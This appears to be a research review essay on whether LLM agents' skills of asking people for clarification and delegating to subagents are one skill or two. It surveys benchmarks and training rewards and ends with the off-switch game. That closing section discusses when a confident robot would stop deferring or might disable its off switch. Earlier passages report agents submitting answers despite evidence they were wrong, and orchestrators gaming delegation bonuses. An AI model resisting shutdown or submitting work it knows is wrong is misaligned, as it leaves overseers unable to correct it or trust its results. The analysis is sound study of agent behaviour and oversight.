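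Deng and colleagues blame overconfidence, and they tested this by changing the rules. When they raised the limit on actions from five to twenty, GPT-5 went from 1.1 questions per task to only 1.9. When they made it ask eight questions before answering, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%. (The paper's introduction gives the starting point as 14%, which was GPT-5's score with a limit of five actions. Eight questions wouldn't fit in five actions, so 20% is the fairer baseline.)

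GPT-5 could evidently ask useful questions that it didn't ask on its own. Every agent had already been told in its prompt that its first understanding was probably incomplete and that it should identify all the missing information, so a hint that something was missing wasn't enough. This fits the idea that asking depends on a disposition to ask as well as on noticing that information is missing. But the same rule helped Claude Sonnet 4 only modestly and made GPT-4o-mini worse. A model that already asks in three-quarters of its rounds needs to ask better questions rather than more of them.

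The paper also reports that scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches with complete questions, rose from 10% to 70% in fifteen months. Models released over the same period stayed between about 6% and 14% on InteractComp. If finding facts in documents and getting them from people were one skill, we would expect InteractComp scores to have risen at least somewhat too.

The flat line partly reflects how Deng and colleagues built the benchmark. They tested their questions on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and revised any that two of the three could answer by searching. This removed questions that the newest models could have solved without asking, so it lowered their scores more than older models' scores. The format is also demanding. To learn about the puck through yes-or-no questions, the agent has to think of a puck first, and the prompt instructs it not to ask the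 user to confirm a complete answer. A purchasing manager could answer an open question directly, with "six weeks". BrowseComp measures searching, which is only part of what an orchestrator does.

### Newer models and forced questions

*FinInteract* (2026) uses the same three replies for ambiguous finance questions. It tests models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, but its forced-question experiment covers three older models.

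| Model | Ambiguity resolved for it | Free to ask | Forced to ask | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.4% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Forcing GPT-5 to ask questions doubled its accuracy in InteractComp but cut it to nearly zero here. The study concludes that the models can't elicit the missing information for themselves. That seems right for GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5 did get some of it when it was free to choose its questions. Perhaps the requirement led it to ask before it had worked out what to ask. The claim that GPT-5 can ask good questions but doesn't bother is a fair description of its behavior on InteractComp, but not on this benchmark.

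Results from the later models in Ask2Decide, a benchmark of planning tasks with hidden facts, also suggest that a model can be willing to ask questions without being able to pick the right ones. GPT-6.1 Sol asked the most questions, but most of its first plans were still unworkable.

### Agents that seem to notice

A model that can notice a gap without asking about it would be more direct evidence that the two are separate. Elfeki and colleagues looked for such cases in HiL-Bench by having Claude Sonnet 4 label more than 3,600 failures. The labels distinguish tool-use errors, reasoning errors, and what the paper calls alignment failures, in which the agent pursues the wrong objective or makes something up.

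The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs. On the database tasks, this accounted for at least three-quarters of their reasoning failures, and access to the ask_human tool made little difference. In one run, GPT-5.4 matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to a column called economic_resilience, although according to the notes it had been given, the production database had no such column. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the GPT models rarely detect that information is missing.

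In 45% of Claude's alignment failures on database tasks, by contrast, the model recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, according to the paper. The paper treats this as confirmation that detecting uncertainty and resolving it are separable skills.

But the 45% is nine failures out of twenty, and all of them come from runs in which the agent had no ask_human tool. Claude couldn't ask anyone, so these runs can't show that it noticed a gap and declined to ask. The runs with the tool are more relevant:

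| Model | Alignment failures | Submitted despite evidence of a wrong answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 34 | 12 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 11 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 21 | 6 | 29% |

There are too few failures for these shares to show a difference between Claude and the GPT models. The label also covers more than noticing a gap, since it applies whenever an agent has explicit evidence that its output is wrong. Typically, on the programming tasks, the agent sees its tests fail and submits the same work again.

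The better evidence comes from reading the runs. On the database tasks, Claude was the only model that wrote that a task was infeasible, for example before it submitted an empty result. Nobody found a similar statement from any model on the programming tasks. So there is some sign that Claude noticed gaps the GPT models missed, but only in one domain, and a model that displays less of its reasoning would give a reader fewer chances to catch it noticing. (The labeller agreed closely with itself when it repeated the work, at a kappa of 0.93. For its agreement with people, the paper reports only spot checks.)

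Gemini's results suggest what can happen when a stuck agent gets someone to ask. Without the ask_human tool, it had 50 tool-use failures on the database tasks, and in 28 of them it never made the critical call. With the tool, it had 17 failures, only three of that kind. Failures from wrong parameters fell from 19 to 14. Their share of all failures, which the paper emphasises, rose from 38% to 82% because the other failures nearly disappeared.

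*AmbiBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, also claims that asking is a separate skill from noticing that information is missing. Its agents followed the norms of dialogue when they asked questions, but they rarely asked. Qwen-3-VL scored 2.4% on its measure of how well agents seek missing information. The study says that the agents can interact but lack the awareness to do so. However, rarely asking doesn't by itself show a lack of awareness, and neither do low scores in HiL-Bench.

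### Handing the noticing to another agent

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) compared two ways of organising a coding agent, using SWE-bench Verified tasks with details removed from the instructions. In one system, a single agent did the work and decided when to ask for clarification. In the other, one agent detected what the instructions had left out and another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent solved 61.2% of the tasks and the pair solved 69.4%.

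*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* cites the paper's June revision, in which an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8% and one with the full instructions solved 70.4%. The pair therefore closed nearly all of the gap caused by the missing details. In the same revision, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 improved by almost the same amount, from 61.6% to 69.4%.

The pair running on Claude asked questions on about 69% of the tasks. On the rest, it solved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that couldn't ask. On the tasks where the pair did ask, it solved 66%, while the same figures imply that the other agent solved only about 44%. So the pair was fairly good at telling which tasks needed a question. Some of those tasks may also have been harder for unrelated reasons, but the 22-point gain suggests that the answers helped.

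The pair also asked its questions earlier. It asked 85% of them in the early and middle stages of the task, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. An agent that is busy writing code may not stop to check its assumptions, so one that only has to look for gaps would catch them sooner.

The model could find more gaps than it did when it worked alone, so a low score for asking doesn't show that a model can't notice them. But we can't tell from the experiment which part of the process improved. The second agent may have noticed more gaps or been more willing to ask about the same ones. Adding it also gave the system a second look at every task, which might have helped even if neither agent had been assigned to look for gaps.

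*CONTRA* (2026) tested the Ask or Assume method on another coding benchmark with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, and reports that the method often misses necessary questions. It attributes this to leaving the decision about asking to the model. Its own method first looks broadly for possible questions and then filters out those that aren't needed. Under the same limit of five questions, this method had the best balance of precision and recall with all four models. The study has a conflict of interest because it is testing a rival to its own method, but the result suggests that separating detection from coding isn't enough by itself.

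### Telling two kinds of doubt apart

The purchasing agent can be unsure because the manager hasn't given a deadline, or because twelve quotes are hard to compare. It should ask her only about the deadline. An agent that can't tell these kinds of uncertainty apart will ask her about problems it should solve itself or hand to a subagent.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report how incomplete a request is separately from their confidence in an action. At each step, the agent rates the request's incompleteness with a number $u$ from 0 to 1, chooses an action, and then rates its confidence in that action with a number $c$. If $u$ is at least 0.5, the agent has to ask for clarification. The paper compares this with simpler methods in which the agent reports only $c$.

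He tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of the requests, and scored whether the agent asked about the incomplete requests and not the complete ones. Averaged over the models, separate numbers raised the F1 score by about 0.28 over the simplest method and by 0.21 over one that also kept a record of earlier confidence. This suggests that models can partly separate doubt about the request from doubt about the next step, at least when the prompt asks them to. But average task success across all five of his benchmarks, including the unaltered ones, fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, and in some failed runs the agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete.

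In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues make a similar distinction between what the user wants and what the model predicts, but they calculate uncertainty over the possible values of each tool's parameters. In the supplier task, the delivery date would be one such parameter.

A model's score on one kind of request can be a poor guide to its score on another. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete household requests but only about 10% of the incomplete shopping requests, while GLM-4.7 asked about 61% of the household requests and 83% of the shopping ones. GPT-OSS-120B decided correctly whether to ask on only 21% of the shopping requests, when random guessing would have been right about half the time. It must have asked more often about complete requests than about incomplete ones, so something other than the missing details was making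 it ask. If noticing what a user left out varies this much between shopping and housework, a gap between a model's scores for asking and delegating could also come from differences between the tasks.

These numbers are also only the models' self-reports. GPT-5.1's action confidence exceeded its success rate on every benchmark. When Matsnev raised the threshold for $u$ from 0.5 to 0.75, its recall on the household tasks fell from 48% to 4%. It probably often gave a $u$ close to 0.5, the value the prompt suggests when at least one detail is open.

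### What a model's internal states could show

A probe avoids relying on what the model says. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. If $h$ is one such list, a typical probe estimates

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from labelled examples. With enough examples of complete and incomplete requests, the probe might learn to tell them apart from $h$ alone, even when the model goes on to guess in silence.

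*Structured but Silent* (2026) cites work that uses a model's hidden states to detect its errors, to detect the risk of hallucination when it selects a tool, or to help decide whether to call a tool at all. The paper examines whether hidden states also represent the particular capabilities a request requires. An orchestrator needs similar information to choose a subagent. But recognizing that a task requires a capability, such as reading files, is different from recognizing that the request lacks information, such as a deadline the manager never gave.

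Researchers don't yet know whether models represent both kinds of gap in the same way. They could train a probe on purchase requests where a price is missing from the shared folder, then test it, without retraining, on requests where the manager has left out her deadline. If the probe worked about as well on the second set, the model would probably be using a similar signal for both. If it worked only on the first, that would suggest the model detects the two kinds of gap separately. The complete and incomplete requests would have to match in length and wording, or the probe might learn only that incomplete requests are shorter.

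Even if a probe worked on both sets, the model might not use the information it detects. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe measures only whether information is available in a representation. Researchers could test whether the model uses it by strengthening or weakening the signal inside the model while it works. If strengthening the signal made the agent send out more subagents but ask the manager no more often, the two skills would share a way of noticing gaps, and something else would be limiting the agent's questions to her.

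## Can each be trained, and does the training carry over?

Training can show more clearly than comparing finished models whether asking and delegating are one skill or two. It changes a single model in a known way, while any two finished models differ in many ways at once.

Researchers have trained agents to ask people for clarification and to delegate to subagents, but in separate experiments. Both kinds of experiment use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. What the agent learns depends heavily on which behaviour the program rewards.

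### Paying for good questions

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on tasks from HiL-Bench, each of which has three to five planted blockers. They ran one experiment on database tasks and another on programming tasks, each with 120 tasks for training and 30 new ones for testing.

They didn't use Ask-F1 itself as the reward, because a single score at the end of a long run tells the model little about which of its questions were good. Instead, each question $q$ earns something immediately:

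$$r(q) = \begin{cases} +0.3 & \text{if } q \text{ targets a blocker} \\ -0.1 & \text{if } q \text{ is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker.} \end{cases}$$

When the run ends, the agent also receives the share of the task's blockers that it found, so the total is

$$R = \sum_t r(q_t) + \frac{\text{blockers found}}{\text{blockers in the task}}.$$

In a task with four blockers, a question that uncovers a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, enough to offset the penalty for five and a half irrelevant questions. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a new blocker. That threshold is sensible for a model that starts out asking too little.

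According to the paper, this reward preserves the Ask-F1 objective, but the two can rank agents differently. An agent that finds three of the four blockers without wasting a question earns 1.65 and has an Ask-F1 of 86%. An agent that finds all four but wastes five questions earns 1.7 but has an Ask-F1 of 62%. The reward's ranking is arguably better here, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail the task.

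The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent solves the task, so any rise in success is a by-product of better questions. It also doesn't penalize useful questions, whereas in the supplier calculation every question to the manager cost 15, however good it was. Training on this reward therefore gives an agent no incentive to learn that some answers aren't worth the interruption.

Training helped in both domains. The share of tasks that the model solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 11% to 24% on databases and from 1% to 7% on programming. Ask-F1 rose as well, even when the model had trained only on the other domain:

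| Tested on | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Programming tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% |

Elfeki and colleagues report same-domain gains of 28 and 17 percentage points in Scale AI's announcement of the benchmark. The other figures appear only as labels on a chart in the paper. The trained model's 46% on databases is higher than either GPT model's score on the full benchmark, but its 21% on programming is lower than the score of any frontier model the team tested.

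The test sets are small. With 30 tasks, each task counts for 3.3 percentage points, so a pass rate of 1% is possible only if the researchers averaged over extra attempts. A pass rate of 24% on 30 tasks has a standard error of up to 8 points, so the rise in solved tasks is weak evidence by itself. The gains in Ask-F1 are larger and are based on roughly a hundred blockers in each domain, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

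### Questions a user can answer

HiL-Bench counts a question as good if the registry holds an answer, but a real user might not know the answer. A second training experiment accounts for this. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter module that asks questions about software issues, such as bug reports. GPT-5 first removes one or more kinds of information from each issue. CLARITI reads what is left and writes all its questions at once. GPT-5 then plays the user, answering from the original text, and a separate agent starts coding with the answers.

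The module first learned from 3,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning on 1,000 other issues. A judge model scores each set of questions at four stages:

1. *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. *Diversity* is the share that are neither generic nor close copies of other questions.
3. *Answerability* is the share whose answers appear in the full issue.
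4. *Relevance* is the average importance of the kinds of information requested.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set that fails one stage gets zero and never reaches the next. The order matters because a user can always answer a question about something already in the issue. Without the first stage, the module could score well on answerability by asking which exit code the program returned, even though the issue already includes exit code 1.

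For the last stage, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used 700 runs to estimate how strongly each kind of information was associated with success. Error messages received the highest weight (0.34) and outside references the lowest (0.065), but the confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers also argue that the information people most often leave out isn't what matters most, but the paper's text and table disagree about what people leave out. In the text, expected behaviour was missing from 65% of the issues studied and error information from 33%. The table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information was missing most often and also mattered most.

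They tested the module on 250 issues. The table includes versions with parts of the training removed.

| Who asks | Issues solved | Answerability | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – |
| Module, trained on examples only | 24.2% | 0.382 | 1.5 |
| Module, no answerability reward | 24.4% | 0.341 | 2.5 |
| Module, no relevance reward | 32.0% | 0.390 | 2.2 |
| CLARITI, full reward | 36.8% | 0.373 | 3.0 |
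| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 0.339 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 5.1 |
| Nobody, with the full issue supplied | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI solved three more issues than GPT-5, effectively a tie, and asked 41% fewer questions. The paper describes CLARITI's result as 88% of what the agent achieves with the full issue. Since the agent already solves 22.4% of issues without asking any questions, a more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the full-issue result each model recovered. CLARITI recovered three-quarters of the gap, and GPT-5, which had no special training for this, recovered about 69%.

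It is less clear why the answerability reward helped. When the researchers removed it, success fell almost to the level without questions, and they conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. But the answerability score fell only from 0.373 to 0.341. GPT-5 nano scored about the same (0.339), asked twice as many questions and still solved 29.6%. The module that learned only from examples scored higher on answerability than CLARITI, but its questions barely helped. So the reward seems to have changed something the score doesn't measure, perhaps which answerable questions the module asked.

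CLARITI learned to ask about different things, directing 26% of its questions at errors, compared with 10% for GPT-5. But it can't open the code, and it has trouble noticing gaps that only a deep understanding of the code would reveal. HiL-Bench found a similar limit when Claude had to ask questions without looking at the database.

The answerability reward also teaches the module what users in particular can answer. "What is the middleware execution order?" counts as a bad question because someone reporting a bug wouldn't know. It would be a good question for a subagent that can read and run the code. An agent that learned to avoid such questions with users could delegate worse if it also avoided them with subagents. So training one skill could teach habits that are wrong for the other, even if the two share a foundation.

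### Paying for delegation

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report for the model of that name, describes the clearest public example of training an orchestrator. Moonshot AI trained the model to split work among subagents that run at the same time. This training updates only the orchestrator's weights and keeps the subagents' weights fixed.

Kimi's own description of the method gives the reward for an answer $y$ to a task $x$ as

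$$r(x, y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x, y).$$

The first term is a bonus for creating subagents to work in parallel, and the second is a bonus for the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term measures how well the system did on the whole task. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the bonuses, which fade during training.

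The first bonus counters what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator has subagents available but does everything itself. Suppose that early in training, an orchestrator solves 50% of its tasks alone and 40% with subagents, because it still divides the work badly. A reward for success alone would teach it to stop delegating before it learned to delegate well. With a temporary bonus of 0.2 for using subagents, delegating earns an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising.

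An orchestrator could exploit the bonus for parallel work by launching a dozen subagents with no sensible division of labour. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls this pseudo-parallelism and identifies the bonus for finished subtasks as the remedy. The remedy is partial, since an orchestrator could still hand out trivial subtasks. Both bonuses fade to zero by the end of training, so delegation then increases the reward only if it improves the result.

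Zhang describes the first bonus as a reward for speed, but Kimi calls it an instantiation reward, which would be given for creating subagents whether or not they save time. According to Zhang's survey, Moonshot has disclosed too little for others to reproduce the training.

Serial collapse resembles under-asking, and pseudo-parallelism resembles over-asking. HiL-Bench's +0.3 reward and Kimi's first bonus both encourage a model to ask or delegate when it would otherwise do too little of either. HiL-Bench's −0.1 penalty and Kimi's bonus for finished subtasks discourage it from asking or delegating to no purpose.

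But the failures have different consequences. An orchestrator that reads all twelve quotes itself takes longer and fills up its context, though it may still choose the right supplier. It can't find a deadline that the manager never wrote down, however much it reads. Serial collapse can therefore happen even when the agent knows exactly what information it lacks, because it may go and get that information itself.

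Kimi's bonuses temporarily supplement a reward for task success, whereas HiL-Bench's rewards for questions are the entire reward, so its training never shifts to rewarding whether asking helped. A developer could combine the two by starting with HiL-Bench's reward and gradually replacing it with one for task success, minus a penalty for each interruption. That would be closer to the decision rule for asking.

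It isn't clear how far Kimi's delegation training generalises. In SwarmBench, where an orchestrator directs subagents that run on other companies' models, Kimi K2.5 came ninth out of ten. The unfamiliar subagents or the different harness may have hurt its performance. The benchmark also has no result for the model before that training, so it can't show how much the training helped or what part of it carried over.

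### Training for cost and new subagents

Kimi's published reward has no term for the cost of a run. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) add one in *E3-ORCH*. Their orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks needed to reach it, assigns them to subagents and uses the results to set the next goal. The subagents are frozen here too.

To judge one decision, they keep everything that happened before it, have the orchestrator decide again, and continue each version to the end. If $n$ continuations follow from a decision and $k$ of them succeed, the performance reward is

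$$R_{\text{perf}} = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\ 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\ n-k+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The formula gives the probability that the decision is better than one that failed every time in the same number of attempts, starting from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely. With four continuations, no successes give a reward of 0.5, one gives 0.78, two give 0.92 and four give nearly 1. The reward thus distinguishes well between a decision that never works and one that sometimes does, and much less well between a decent decision and an excellent one.

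A second reward compares each decision's cost with the average cost of its alternatives. A third, called planning completeness, checks whether a plan has the right format and runs successfully. This test is narrower than its name suggests, since a plan to collect prices from twelve suppliers could receive full marks even if it left out delivery times.

Liu and colleagues report that the trained orchestrator beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks and also worked with configurations of subagents introduced only at test time. The orchestrator reads a short profile of each subagent's abilities, cost and tools, so in principle it can use a subagent it has not encountered before. This transfer between answerers is more relevant to our question than transfer between subjects. However, the new answerers were all AI agents, and none held a private preference or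 had authority over the task.

Training can also target questions between agents, as in AgentAsk. Its reward and penalty are equal, so on those terms alone a question is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to settle the matter. In HiL-Bench, the immediate reward alone makes a question worthwhile at a 25% chance of success. A module trained for quick exchanges between agents could therefore ask a manager too few questions, even if it had noticed everything it needed to know.

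Zhang's survey divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which one to use, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop. Among 84 works collected up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. To stop well, an agent must judge whether it has enough information, as it must before asking anyone. Asking the user isn't among the five decisions, so training all five would still leave it out.

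### What carried over from databases to code

The HiL-Bench experiment is the best evidence so far that training models to ask for clarification can generalise. Training on programming tasks raised Ask-F1 on database tasks by 12 points, compared with 28 for training on database tasks. Training on database tasks raised Ask-F1 on programming tasks by 8 points, compared with 17 for training on programming tasks. In each direction, a little under half of the improvement carried over.

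Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, and didn't learn rules specific to either domain. The first claim is plausible, but more than half of the gain didn't transfer when the domain changed, so the model probably also learned some things specific to databases or code.

What did carry over has simpler explanations. Both domains use the same question tool and the same judge, which rejects broad questions and gives at most one answer at a time. A model could learn in either domain to ask narrow questions about one detail. It could also learn to expect several gaps in every task, because every training task has them. Database tasks have four on average and programming tasks about three and a half, so a habit of asking four specific questions per task would help in both.

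Precision rose along with recall after transfer, so the model wasn't just asking extra questions at random. But learning how to phrase a question could also raise both. A good test would be to give the trained model tasks with nothing missing. It should ask few questions if it had learned to recognise gaps, but it would still look for them if it had learned that tasks contain about four. The researchers don't report this test for the trained model.

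Another possibility is that training mostly made the model more willing to ask. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions alone can greatly increase how often some agents ask, and a model that starts with an Ask-F1 of 4% could improve a lot this way. That willingness would carry over from databases to code even if the model got no better at noticing what is missing. So transfer between domains fits all three hypotheses about asking and delegating, because the agent was talking to the same supposed human in both domains.

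### The human is a model

In HiL-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B stands in for the human who answers questions sent through the ask_human tool. In the notation for subagents, $\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$, this simulated human has an instruction to match questions, a context that holds the answers, no tools, and Llama as its model. The exchange is somewhat like asking a person because the trained agent can't see or choose that context. In every other respect, the agent is querying a well-informed subagent.

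CLARITI also uses a model, GPT-5, to answer for the user. Both experiments therefore support two possible conclusions. They may already show that agents can learn to get information from other models, and that calling the answerer "human" makes no difference. Or they may show how to train agents to ask people, with models as acceptable stand-ins. We can't tell which, because neither experiment varied who was answering.

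The simulated user is in some ways easier to deal with than the purchasing manager it stands in for. It replies at once and never forgets a detail. It also always has a definite answer, because HiL-Bench requires each blocker to have one exact resolution. A real manager might say that she prefers six weeks but could accept eight at the right price, or that she has to check with production. She might also change her mind when she sees the quotes. An agent trained only with such simulated users gets no practice with a reluctant or undecided person.

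The simulated user is worse in other ways. It rejects broad questions that a real manager would probably answer, and it makes mistakes. Elfeki and colleagues found that Llama recognised 91% of the questions human annotators had marked relevant. At the same error rate in training, the agent would have received a penalty of 0.1 instead of a reward of 0.3 for about one relevant question in eleven. The agent may have learned which questions Llama accepts, as well as which ones annotators consider relevant.

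Researchers could train the agent with the model and test it with people. A few hundred conversations with volunteers who knew the missing facts would show whether the trained agent kept its advantage when replies were slow, vague or mistaken. If it did, the agent would have learned more than how to use the registry.

### An experiment with two labels

The most direct test would keep the missing information and the answers the same and change only who seems to be answering. In one version of each task, the agent has a tool called ask_manager, described as sending a message to the purchasing manager. In the other, the tool is called ask_subagent and described as contacting another AI agent with access to the relevant background. The same program answers in both versions, with the same words and after the same delay.

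The researchers would train one copy of a model only with the manager and another only with the subagent, then test both copies, and the untrained model, on both versions. Suppose the untrained model scores $s_0$ on new tasks with the manager, the copy trained with the manager scores $s_M$, and the copy trained with the subagent scores $s_A$. The share of the gain that carries over is

$$T_{A \to M} = \frac{s_A - s_0}{s_M - s_0}.$$

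Reversing the roles in the same calculation gives $T_{M \to A}$. For comparison, transfer between domains in HiL-Bench is 43% and 47% on this measure. If changing the label reduces transfer much less than changing the domain does, the two kinds of asking are more alike than asking about databases and asking about code.

It would also help to measure noticing separately. After each test run, the researchers could rewind a copy of the conversation to the point before the first question and instruct the agent to list everything it still needed to know. The three hypotheses then predict different results for the copy that trained only with the subagent:

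| Hypothesis | Lists gaps better? | Asks the manager better questions, at better times? |
|---|---|---|
| One skill | Yes | Yes |
| Two separate skills | No, for gaps only the manager can fill | No |
| Shared noticing, separate disposition to ask people | Yes | Only after further training or instructions |

A weakness of the label test is that an agent might ignore the label because the two tools work identically. Transfer would then be nearly perfect, which would rule out a strong reluctance to approach anything called a person but provide little evidence about whether the agent could judge what a real manager knows.

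A second version should therefore make the two sources realistic. The subagent can open the production plan but can't state a preference. The manager can set a deadline but doesn't remember every quote, and her time costs more. Each run offers only one source, and the missing fact is always one it could provide. The agent trained with the subagent would have to recognise new kinds of gap and ask about them appropriately. If transfer dropped sharply between the first version and the second, most of the difference would be in knowing what each source can answer.

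Both versions need some tasks with nothing missing, to catch agents that have learned to ask every time. They also need a copy of the model that trains for just as long on complete tasks, because practice with the harness alone could improve a model's scores. And they need many more than 30 test tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 25% and 35%, researchers would need about 330 tasks in each condition, or fewer if they compared the copies on the same tasks.

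Part of this is possible without new training. Moonshot could run HiL-Bench on versions of Kimi K2.5 from before and after its delegation training, and Scale AI could test its trained Qwen model as an orchestrator in SwarmBench. These comparisons would be rougher, since the rewards and tasks differ. But if Kimi were no more likely to ask about a planted blocker after the delegation training, that would still be evidence against the simplest version of the one-skill account.

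## Is asking a person for permission different from asking for a fact?

Suppose the purchasing manager has set a limit of $20,000, and the only supplier who can meet her six-week deadline charges $21,000. The agent has every price and date it needs, but it still has to choose whether to place the order anyway, drop it, or ask her.

One could call this a request for information like any other, since the agent doesn't know whether she would accept the extra cost. But her answer also authorises the order, which no fact can do. If permission is only a kind of information, an agent that is good at noticing what it doesn't know and judging how useful an answer would be should also know when to seek approval; otherwise, it needs another skill.

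### The off-switch game

The best case for treating permission as information comes from a small mathematical model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what she values. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

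Suppose the over-budget order is worth +10 if the manager would accept the extra cost, which has a probability of 0.8, and −20 if she wouldn't. Placing the order without asking has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. If the agent asks and she knows whether she would accept the cost, she approves the order if she would and stops it if she wouldn't, so asking has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$.

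In general, the robot's incentive to wait for a rational human is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}.$$

The first term is the gain from waiting instead of switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting instead of acting at once. Here they are 8 and 4, so waiting beats the better alternative by 4. The incentive to wait is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the value of information again, because the robot learns from her decision whether $U$ is above or below zero.

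The agent could send the same question to a subagent. If the subagent knows nothing about the manager's preferences and approves 90% of such plans regardless of their content, asking it is worth $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, which is less than acting without asking anyone. But a subagent that has read her past orders might predict her decision correctly 80% of the time. Following its advice is then worth $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 5.6$, which is better than acting alone but worse than asking her. If taking up her time reduced the value of asking her by more than 2.4, the subagent would be the better choice. The choice depends on how well the one asked knows what she wants and on the burden of asking, not on whether the one asked is human.

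### When the agent is sure

The agent has less incentive to ask as it becomes more certain. If it is sure the order is worth +10, it gains nothing by asking a perfectly rational manager, and it loses something by asking one who sometimes refuses good orders by mistake. If she makes the wrong decision one time in twenty, the agent should ask her when it is 80% sure the order is good, but act alone once it is more than about 97% sure.

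Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version of this trade-off. They assume that the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the human lets an action go ahead with probability $\pi(U)$. The incentive to wait is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly her approval rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions follow what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose if she overrode it at random. With no uncertainty, only the loss remains. Their example of a case where a machine should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, since the car knows what to do and the toddler doesn't.

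This result weakens the hope that uncertainty alone will keep AI systems deferential, because a capable agent usually becomes more certain as it learns. Later work has extended the model without removing the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns the human's utilities from preferences she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

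One reply is that an agent can be certain about what a person values and still lack facts that she has. For example, the manager might know that the supplier is about to go bankrupt. This gives the agent a reason to defer in some cases, but only by turning the request for permission back into a request for a fact.

Another is that developers can build agents that stay uncertain. But in simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that point made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their model makes the human the only source of information about her preferences. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it can from them, and then decide for itself. In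 an office, that would mean sending a subagent through the manager's old emails to predict her answer.

An agent can also have a reason to defer that doesn't depend on its own uncertainty. *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks them not to undermine appropriate human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Anthropic argues that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without realising it. The relevant uncertainty is that of the people who have to decide whether to trust the agent. This is a good explanation of why an agent that is certain should still defer, but it covers less than asking for permission does. It concerns people's ability to check AI systems, for example by telling one to stop, and Anthropic adds that supporting oversight doesn't mean obeying every user.

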